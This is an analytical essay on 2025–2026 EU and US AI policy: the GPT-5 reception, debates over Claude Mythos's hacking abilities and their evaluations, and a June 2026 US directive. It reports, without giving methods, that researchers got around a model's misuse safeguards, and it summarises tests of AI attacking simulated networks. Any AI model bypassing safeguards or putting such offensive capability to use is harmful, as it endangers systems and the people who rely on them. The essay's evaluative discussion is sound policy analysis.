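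Beliefs about what AI can do seem to have had little direct influence on the amendment. An official who thought AI was overrated might have wanted to relax the rules for the most capable models, but the amendment didn't change when those rules start. An official who took von der Leyen's forecast seriously should have wanted the rules on hiring sooner, since employers would have more reason to hand decisions to a machine that reasoned almost like a person. Yet six months after forecasting such machines for 2026, the Commission proposed a change that could delay the hiring rules until December 2027. Either it didn't connect the forecast to the hiring rules, or it cared more about the burden on companies.

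The forecast may have had an indirect influence. People who expect AI to transform the economy within a few years will worry more about falling behind the United States and China, and will be less willing to accept rules that slow European companies. The Commission expressed both the expectation and the worry in its AI Continent plan. But many of the companies that wanted a delay were users of AI, and would have complained about paperwork and missing standards whatever they thought of AI's future.

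People also don't need a theory of machine reasoning to judge the harm from the delay. If a program wrongly rejects 2% of the qualified applicants it screens, and employers use it on 500,000 of them a year, it would wrongly reject about 13,000 people during a 16-month delay. The rules might have prevented those rejections or helped people challenge them. The rules exist mainly because programs make such mistakes, though a more capable program might make fewer.

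### From investment to pacing

In the spring of 2025 von der Leyen and the Commission used the prospect of human-like AI to argue for flexible spending and bigger computers. By September 2026 she was drawing a different conclusion from rapid progress. In her State of the Union address she called for "pacing" the most advanced models because of their disruptive potential, and promised to work more closely on safety with countries such as Canada and Britain (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). She also said the EU would bring AI laboratories together to discuss how public authorities could help them with this pacing (Stanciuc, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, 2026). She had asked for precautions before, in 2023, when she called on companies to adopt a code of conduct.

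Members of the European Parliament had mixed reactions to the new position. Skeptics pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). Their doubts were about Europe's power over these companies, which is limited mainly to what they sell in the EU, not about whether the models reason.

A month later, 59 scientists, entrepreneurs and other leaders cited the speed of AI progress as a reason for more investment and simpler rules. They warned in The54's *Europe Cannot Sleep Through the AI Revolution* (2026) that whatever the 2028–2034 budget doesn't secure "will not exist before 2035". They wanted EU governments to commit the money now, in the same budget that von der Leyen had wanted to keep flexible because nobody could tell where AI was heading.

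## From GPT-5 to Claude Mythos: the change in US federal policy, 2025 to 2026

Three months after von der Leyen told Europeans to expect AI to approach human reasoning by 2026, officials in Washington said that such forecasts had failed. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, on 7 August 2025, and many users found it only slightly better than the models they already had. Ten months later the same administration ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of its two newest models because it feared that hostile users could get past the models' safeguards.

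### GPT-5 and the "Doomer narratives"

OpenAI handled the launch of GPT-5 badly. *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, lists a fault in the software that chose which version of the model answered each question, tight usage limits, and a new personality that users disliked. The name probably did more lasting damage. People expected a new whole number to mean a much bigger model trained with far more computing power, but GPT-5 was a refinement. OpenAI had also released several better models since GPT-4, so users compared GPT-5 with o3, released that April, and the improvement looked small.

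Gary Marcus wrote in The New York Times that GPT-5 showed "decisively that scaling has lost steam", meaning that making models bigger no longer improved them much. He wanted governments to rethink policies that were based on inflated expectations. But GPT-5 was not a big enough increase in size to test his claim.

David Sacks, a technology investor who was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, went further two days after the launch. "The Doomer narratives were wrong", he wrote on X, in a post that Marginal Revolution reprinted in *David Sacks is correct*. He meant forecasts that one company's model would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), improve itself and leave every rival behind. He argued that the leading models scored about the same on benchmarks, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that each model was developing its own strengths.

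Sacks thought this was close to the best possible outcome. Five American companies were competing, so no single company or government would control AI. Free models that anyone could download offered 80–90% of the ability for 10–20% of the cost. People still had to set the goals, supply the context and check the results, so he considered predictions of mass unemployment "as overhyped as AGI itself". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was now "effectively proven wrong".

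The rest of Sacks's statement was more careful than its opening line. He praised the companies' progress and acknowledged that the race "could change". He was also right that no model had gained a runaway lead. But in August 2025 nobody could yet refute the forecasts he had in mind, because their dates hadn't arrived. *AI 2027*, the best known of them, had come out only four months earlier and predicted a runaway lead in 2027. Krishnan's claim was even weaker, because one disappointing product can't prove anything about the next several years. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's president said that a new model might qualify as AGI. He had a product to sell, but AI-assisted proofs of famous conjectures followed within weeks.

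There was good evidence against a slowdown at the time. Transformer pointed out that GPT-5 fell exactly on METR's exponential trend for software tasks. OpenAI systems had also just reached gold-medal standard at the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. But METR also found that AI agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that nobody could use without tidying it up, so test scores probably overstated how useful the agents were.

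The evidence on jobs was weaker. In *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, Lichtenberg (2025) answered Sacks with a survey showing a 140% jump in layoffs that July, nearly half of them linked to AI and "technological updates". One month of layoffs can't show a lasting trend, and a "technological update" may not involve AI.

Sacks's reasons for calm also depended on which danger he had in mind. Competition makes it harder for one company to dominate, but it also makes misuse harder to prevent. If five companies sell models that can write attack code, all five sets of safeguards have to hold, and a criminal who downloads a free model can remove its safeguards altogether.

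### Did doubt cause the hands-off policy?

The administration and its allies in Congress tried to override state AI laws (preemption) both before and after GPT-5's release. If they did so because they doubted AI's abilities, the attempts should have come after the doubts.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. On 23 July Trump called for a single national framework when he announced his AI Action Plan. After leaving the White House, Dean Ball, who had worked on the plan, said in an interview quoted by Transformer that a national framework did not mean a moratorium. He also dismissed the idea that companies might earn protection from state laws and lawsuits merely by publishing some documents about their models, which he thought no American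 would find just.

After GPT-5 came out, Republican leaders tried and failed to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states with the loss of some broadband funding. A president can't cancel a state law himself, so he still needed Congress. By the end of 2026 the main federal bills on frontier AI would have left stronger state laws in place.

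Supporters of preemption argued that fifty sets of rules would burden companies and that America had to stay ahead of China. Neither argument depends on AI being weak, and the second makes little sense unless AI is powerful. GPT-5's reception gave people who already wanted fewer rules another reason to think that was safe. It may also have made officials less willing to prepare for dangerous models, a concern raised in Transformer, but that effect is hard to measure. Newsom still signed California's SB 53 less than eight weeks after GPT-5 launched.

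### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it declined to sell to the public. It gave about 50 organisations access through *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to groups that work on open-source security.

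Anthropic wrote that AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Finding a flaw might mean noticing that a program never checks the length of incoming messages, and exploiting it would then mean writing a message that makes the program do what the attacker wants. Anthropic claimed a large improvement in both skills. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, some in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security.

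Claude Mythos drew strong public reactions. Thomas Friedman interrupted his New York Times column on the war with Iran to warn that every criminal and terrorist might soon be able to hack any major infrastructure. Yann LeCun, who had left Meta by then, wrote "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion", according to TelecomLive's *Meta's most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the fear mostly "marketing hype" in an interview posted as *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*.

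In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus argued that Anthropic had switched off a protection that real systems use, that free models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only a modest improvement on recent models. He felt that "we were played", but he also took the demonstration as proof that America needed to get its regulation in order.

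In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, pointed out that earlier models could also find and exploit flaws. In 2024 researchers had found that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of a set of known flaws, and an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found more than 500 unknown ones. On a well-known benchmark, Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which Newport considered solid but incremental progress. He was right that the skill wasn't new, but the improvement is more impressive when measured by the failure rate, which fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%.

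### The test with small models

LeCun was replying to *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, a post from AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws. AISLE's Stanislav Fort took flaws that Anthropic had publicised, isolated the code containing each one, and showed it to eight small, cheap models. All eight found the flaw that Anthropic had featured most prominently, which was in FreeBSD, another operating system. Only one fully worked out the old OpenBSD flaw, which is much subtler.

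In this test, Fort's models were given the right function, often with a hint about what to look for, whereas Anthropic's model had to search whole programs. Fort acknowledged this and argued that a good automated system would narrow the search in the same way. He had not shown that in this test, but *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* describes a later one in which AISLE narrowed the search automatically and rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw with cheap models.

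A reader then asked whether the small models could tell when someone had repaired the code. Fort ran both versions three times:

| Model | Found the flaw in the original code | Recognised that the repaired code was safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
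| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The six models were right 18 times out of 18 on the flawed code and 6 times out of 18 on the repaired code. A program that always answered "flawed" would also have scored 18 out of 18 on the first test, so that score alone doesn't show that the models' answers depended on the code. Pfungst faced a similar problem with the horse Clever Hans, and had to check whether its right answers depended on the question.

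False alarms matter more as the amount of code grows. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one contains a serious flaw. A model that always spots the flaw but also wrongly reports 5% of the sound functions will produce about 500 false reports, and someone has to read them all. Fort openly reported the results of the second test and took them as support for his view that the system around a model matters more than the model.

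Semgrep, which also sells tools for checking code, got a different result. For *Needles and haystacks*, it gave several models the whole file containing a flaw Mythos had found, and none identified the flaw correctly. They came closer when shown only the right function, though none was reliable, and they succeeded once Semgrep described how the flaw worked. Semgrep and AISLE disagree about how much help the models need, which probably depends on the wording of the prompts. Neither result supports LeCun's dismissal, because finding the right function in a large program is much of the work of finding a flaw.

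Newport's article also counted one small-model test as two. He wrote that the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts free models, had run the experiment, then cited Fort's experiment as further evidence. A reader pointed out in the comments that the head of Hugging Face had only been passing on AISLE's result.

### Attacking a whole network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) avoided the argument over isolated code by giving Mythos a simulated company network to attack. The simulation, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps from first exploration to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reported that Mythos was the first model to complete the simulation, which it did in three of ten attempts. Mythos completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next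 best model, Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking puzzles. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of them.

Nobody was defending these test networks, and the model started with access to them and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems, and left open whether it could break into well-defended ones. This supports Marcus's point that tests are easier than real life, but many real networks are also weakly defended. Trump's June order singles out rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as places that need better tools.

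In May AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It used a second simulation as well, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment:

| Simulation | Earlier version of Mythos | Newer version of Mythos | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | None | 3 of 10 | None |

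Ten attempts are too few to rank the models by these results alone. Two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons.

AISI also measures hacking tasks by how long they would take a human, and tracks the length that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI couldn't measure well by how much because its tasks were too short. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time. METR had the same problem with software tasks. According to *The Mythos Boomerang*, METR estimated that Mythos could complete tasks longer than 16 hours at a 50% success rate, but it can't measure reliably beyond 16 hours with its current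 tasks.

### Epoch AI's review

On 11 June the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the most thorough attempt to settle the dispute. It examined finding vulnerabilities separately from exploiting them, which most people arguing about Mythos had not done.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single score for each model and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview, a model from April, had the score that the line predicted for November, about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Mythos therefore looks clearly better than the trend, but the size of its lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain.

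The score has some weaknesses. Several results came from the developers' own documents, and much of the jump came from four sets of tests, one of them Anthropic's. Epoch AI also had to guess the highest possible score on some benchmarks. In ExploitGym, for example, models try to take control of a program using each of 898 real flaws, but only about 60–70% of those flaws allow it. Epoch AI set the ceiling at 65% and found that other plausible ceilings made little difference.

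It also explained why sensible people had thought Mythos no better than GPT-5.5. There were two versions of Mythos Preview. The skeptics had data only on an early version from inside Anthropic, which some evaluators had tested and which was very close to GPT-5.5. The Glasswing partners received and used a much stronger one. Several of the older benchmarks were also too easy by then to show which model was better, because both scored near the maximum. Newer, harder tests revealed the difference.

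The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear, because no public benchmark was hard enough. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations, and found 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June.

But the organisations were also spending far more on searching for flaws. If a company pays for four times as much searching and finds 3.6 times as many flaws, its new model may be no better than the old one. A fair comparison would give an older model the same code and budget.

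Some of the partners' reports favour Anthropic. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos as highly as elite human researchers, though Mythos found no new kinds of flaw. But in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI suggests that those tools had already found everything Mythos could find. Curl may also have had few flaws left, in which case the result is weak evidence of how Mythos would do on ordinary software.

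Epoch AI thinks Mythos got better at finding flaws mostly by raising fewer false alarms and judging more accurately which flaws were serious. Mythos could often check a suspected flaw by building a working exploit for it, which would save people a great deal of time, as the example of the 10,000 functions shows. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, as Anthropic's critics said, so Anthropic may have overstated the advance there. But it was right about exploiting flaws, and the critics were wrong to conclude that little had changed.

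### The orders of June 2026

The government had started to act before Epoch AI published its review:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May | Trump postpones signing an order on advanced AI |
| 2 June | Trump signs a revised order on voluntary early access |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from using either model |
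| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the remaining controls |

Trump postponed the order at short notice, after the White House had invited the heads of AI companies to the ceremony (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). He said he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). The main change in the revised version was that the government would see new models up to 30 days early instead of 90. A former counsel to Vice President Vance, writing in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), called this a minor win for the industry and for advocates such as Sacks, and thought the rest of the order was much the same.

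Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency tests models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered". Developers may then choose to give the government early access. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Testing what a model can do lets officials avoid the question of whether it reasons and the weaknesses of counting computing operations. But the tests are classified, so outsiders can't check how well they work.

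Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter forbidding any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone.

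The letter didn't explain the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that Fable had identified several software flaws and shown how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often.

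On the public evidence, the directive looks like a false alarm. Hundreds of millions of people lost a product for 18 days because of something they could also have done with competing products. But nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic, and the government has not published its own. Anthropic's tests also show only that the Amazon researchers obtained little, and a more determined attacker might have obtained more by building on their method.

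Anthropic argued in April that Mythos was uniquely capable, and in June that other models could do what the government feared. The claims are consistent because the second concerned a few simple tasks rather than everything the model could do. Each claim also served the company's interests at the time, as Tyndall's two descriptions of science had served his.

Neither side had a rule for deciding when a bypass is serious enough to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The rule would score a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others can discover it. The first criterion is Casado's question about added danger. A company scoring its own product would benefit from a low score, so someone else should probably do the scoring.

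### Why the government changed course

New evidence about AI's abilities is the simplest explanation for the June order. Most of the order concerns hacking, the skill in which Mythos had surprised people. Anthropic says it began working with officials on the approach behind the order about two weeks after the Mythos announcement. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers, also links the order to growing attention to what the models could do to computer systems.

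The administration's dispute with Anthropic might explain the June directive. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

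Three facts suggest that the quarrel was not the whole explanation. The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, which had little reason to invent a problem. The government lifted the controls within three weeks. It also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to approved partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic, however, received an order rather than a request. The reported bypass probably gave officials a reason to act, and bad relations may have made them act more harshly.

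Rivalry with China helps to explain why Trump delayed the order and kept it voluntary, and why the directive applied to foreigners. It also made a long ban hard to defend. As the controls ended, a Chinese model matched a leading American one on important hacking benchmarks, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back*. Sacks had been right that the leading models would stay close in performance, so restricting one company could not keep an ability out of foreign hands for long.

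Officials could change policy without changing their minds about AGI. Someone could believe everything Sacks wrote in 2025 and still worry about a program that takes over company networks. The change was also limited, because the order let companies decide whether to give early access and the only compulsory measure lasted 18 days.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Many of Anthropic's critics thought the company was advertising. Newport quoted a commentator who compared its launches to those of the iPhone, "except here the product is existential dread". *Against credulous AI hype* argues that people should read the documents released with a new model as advertisements to customers and investors. Anthropic had something to gain, as investors valued it at $965 billion in May and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

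The critics also had a precedent that gave them good reason to wait for proof in April 2026. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would misuse it. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Sacks had made a related charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was frightening politicians into passing laws that would burden its smaller competitors. SB 53 fits this charge poorly, since it spares smaller companies its heaviest duties. The directive fits even less well, because Anthropic lost the use of its own models when the government came to fear them, though the company could hardly have planned for that.

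Both sides of this argument receive money from the AI industry, so that funding is not a reason to dismiss only one of them. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million to oppose strict laws on AI companies. Anthropic, which warns about the risks of AI, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports regulation.

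The charge of marketing concerns Anthropic's motives for speaking, and it may be partly correct. Keeping a product from most customers loses sales, but it can also make the product seem more desirable, so the restricted release doesn't show whether the company was sincere. But marketing can't explain why Mythos finished AISI's simulated attack when no earlier model had. Vinsel's criticism of people who repeat a seller's claims applies to Friedman, who took the claims further than Anthropic had, but not to AISI or Epoch AI, which checked them.

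Newport recommended discounting almost everything AI companies claim until someone independent has verified it. In this case, following that rule would have delayed an official only briefly, because AISI published its first results the same month. But AISI could test Mythos only because Anthropic had given it access, and a company with a more dangerous model and fewer achievements to publicize might not allow such testing.
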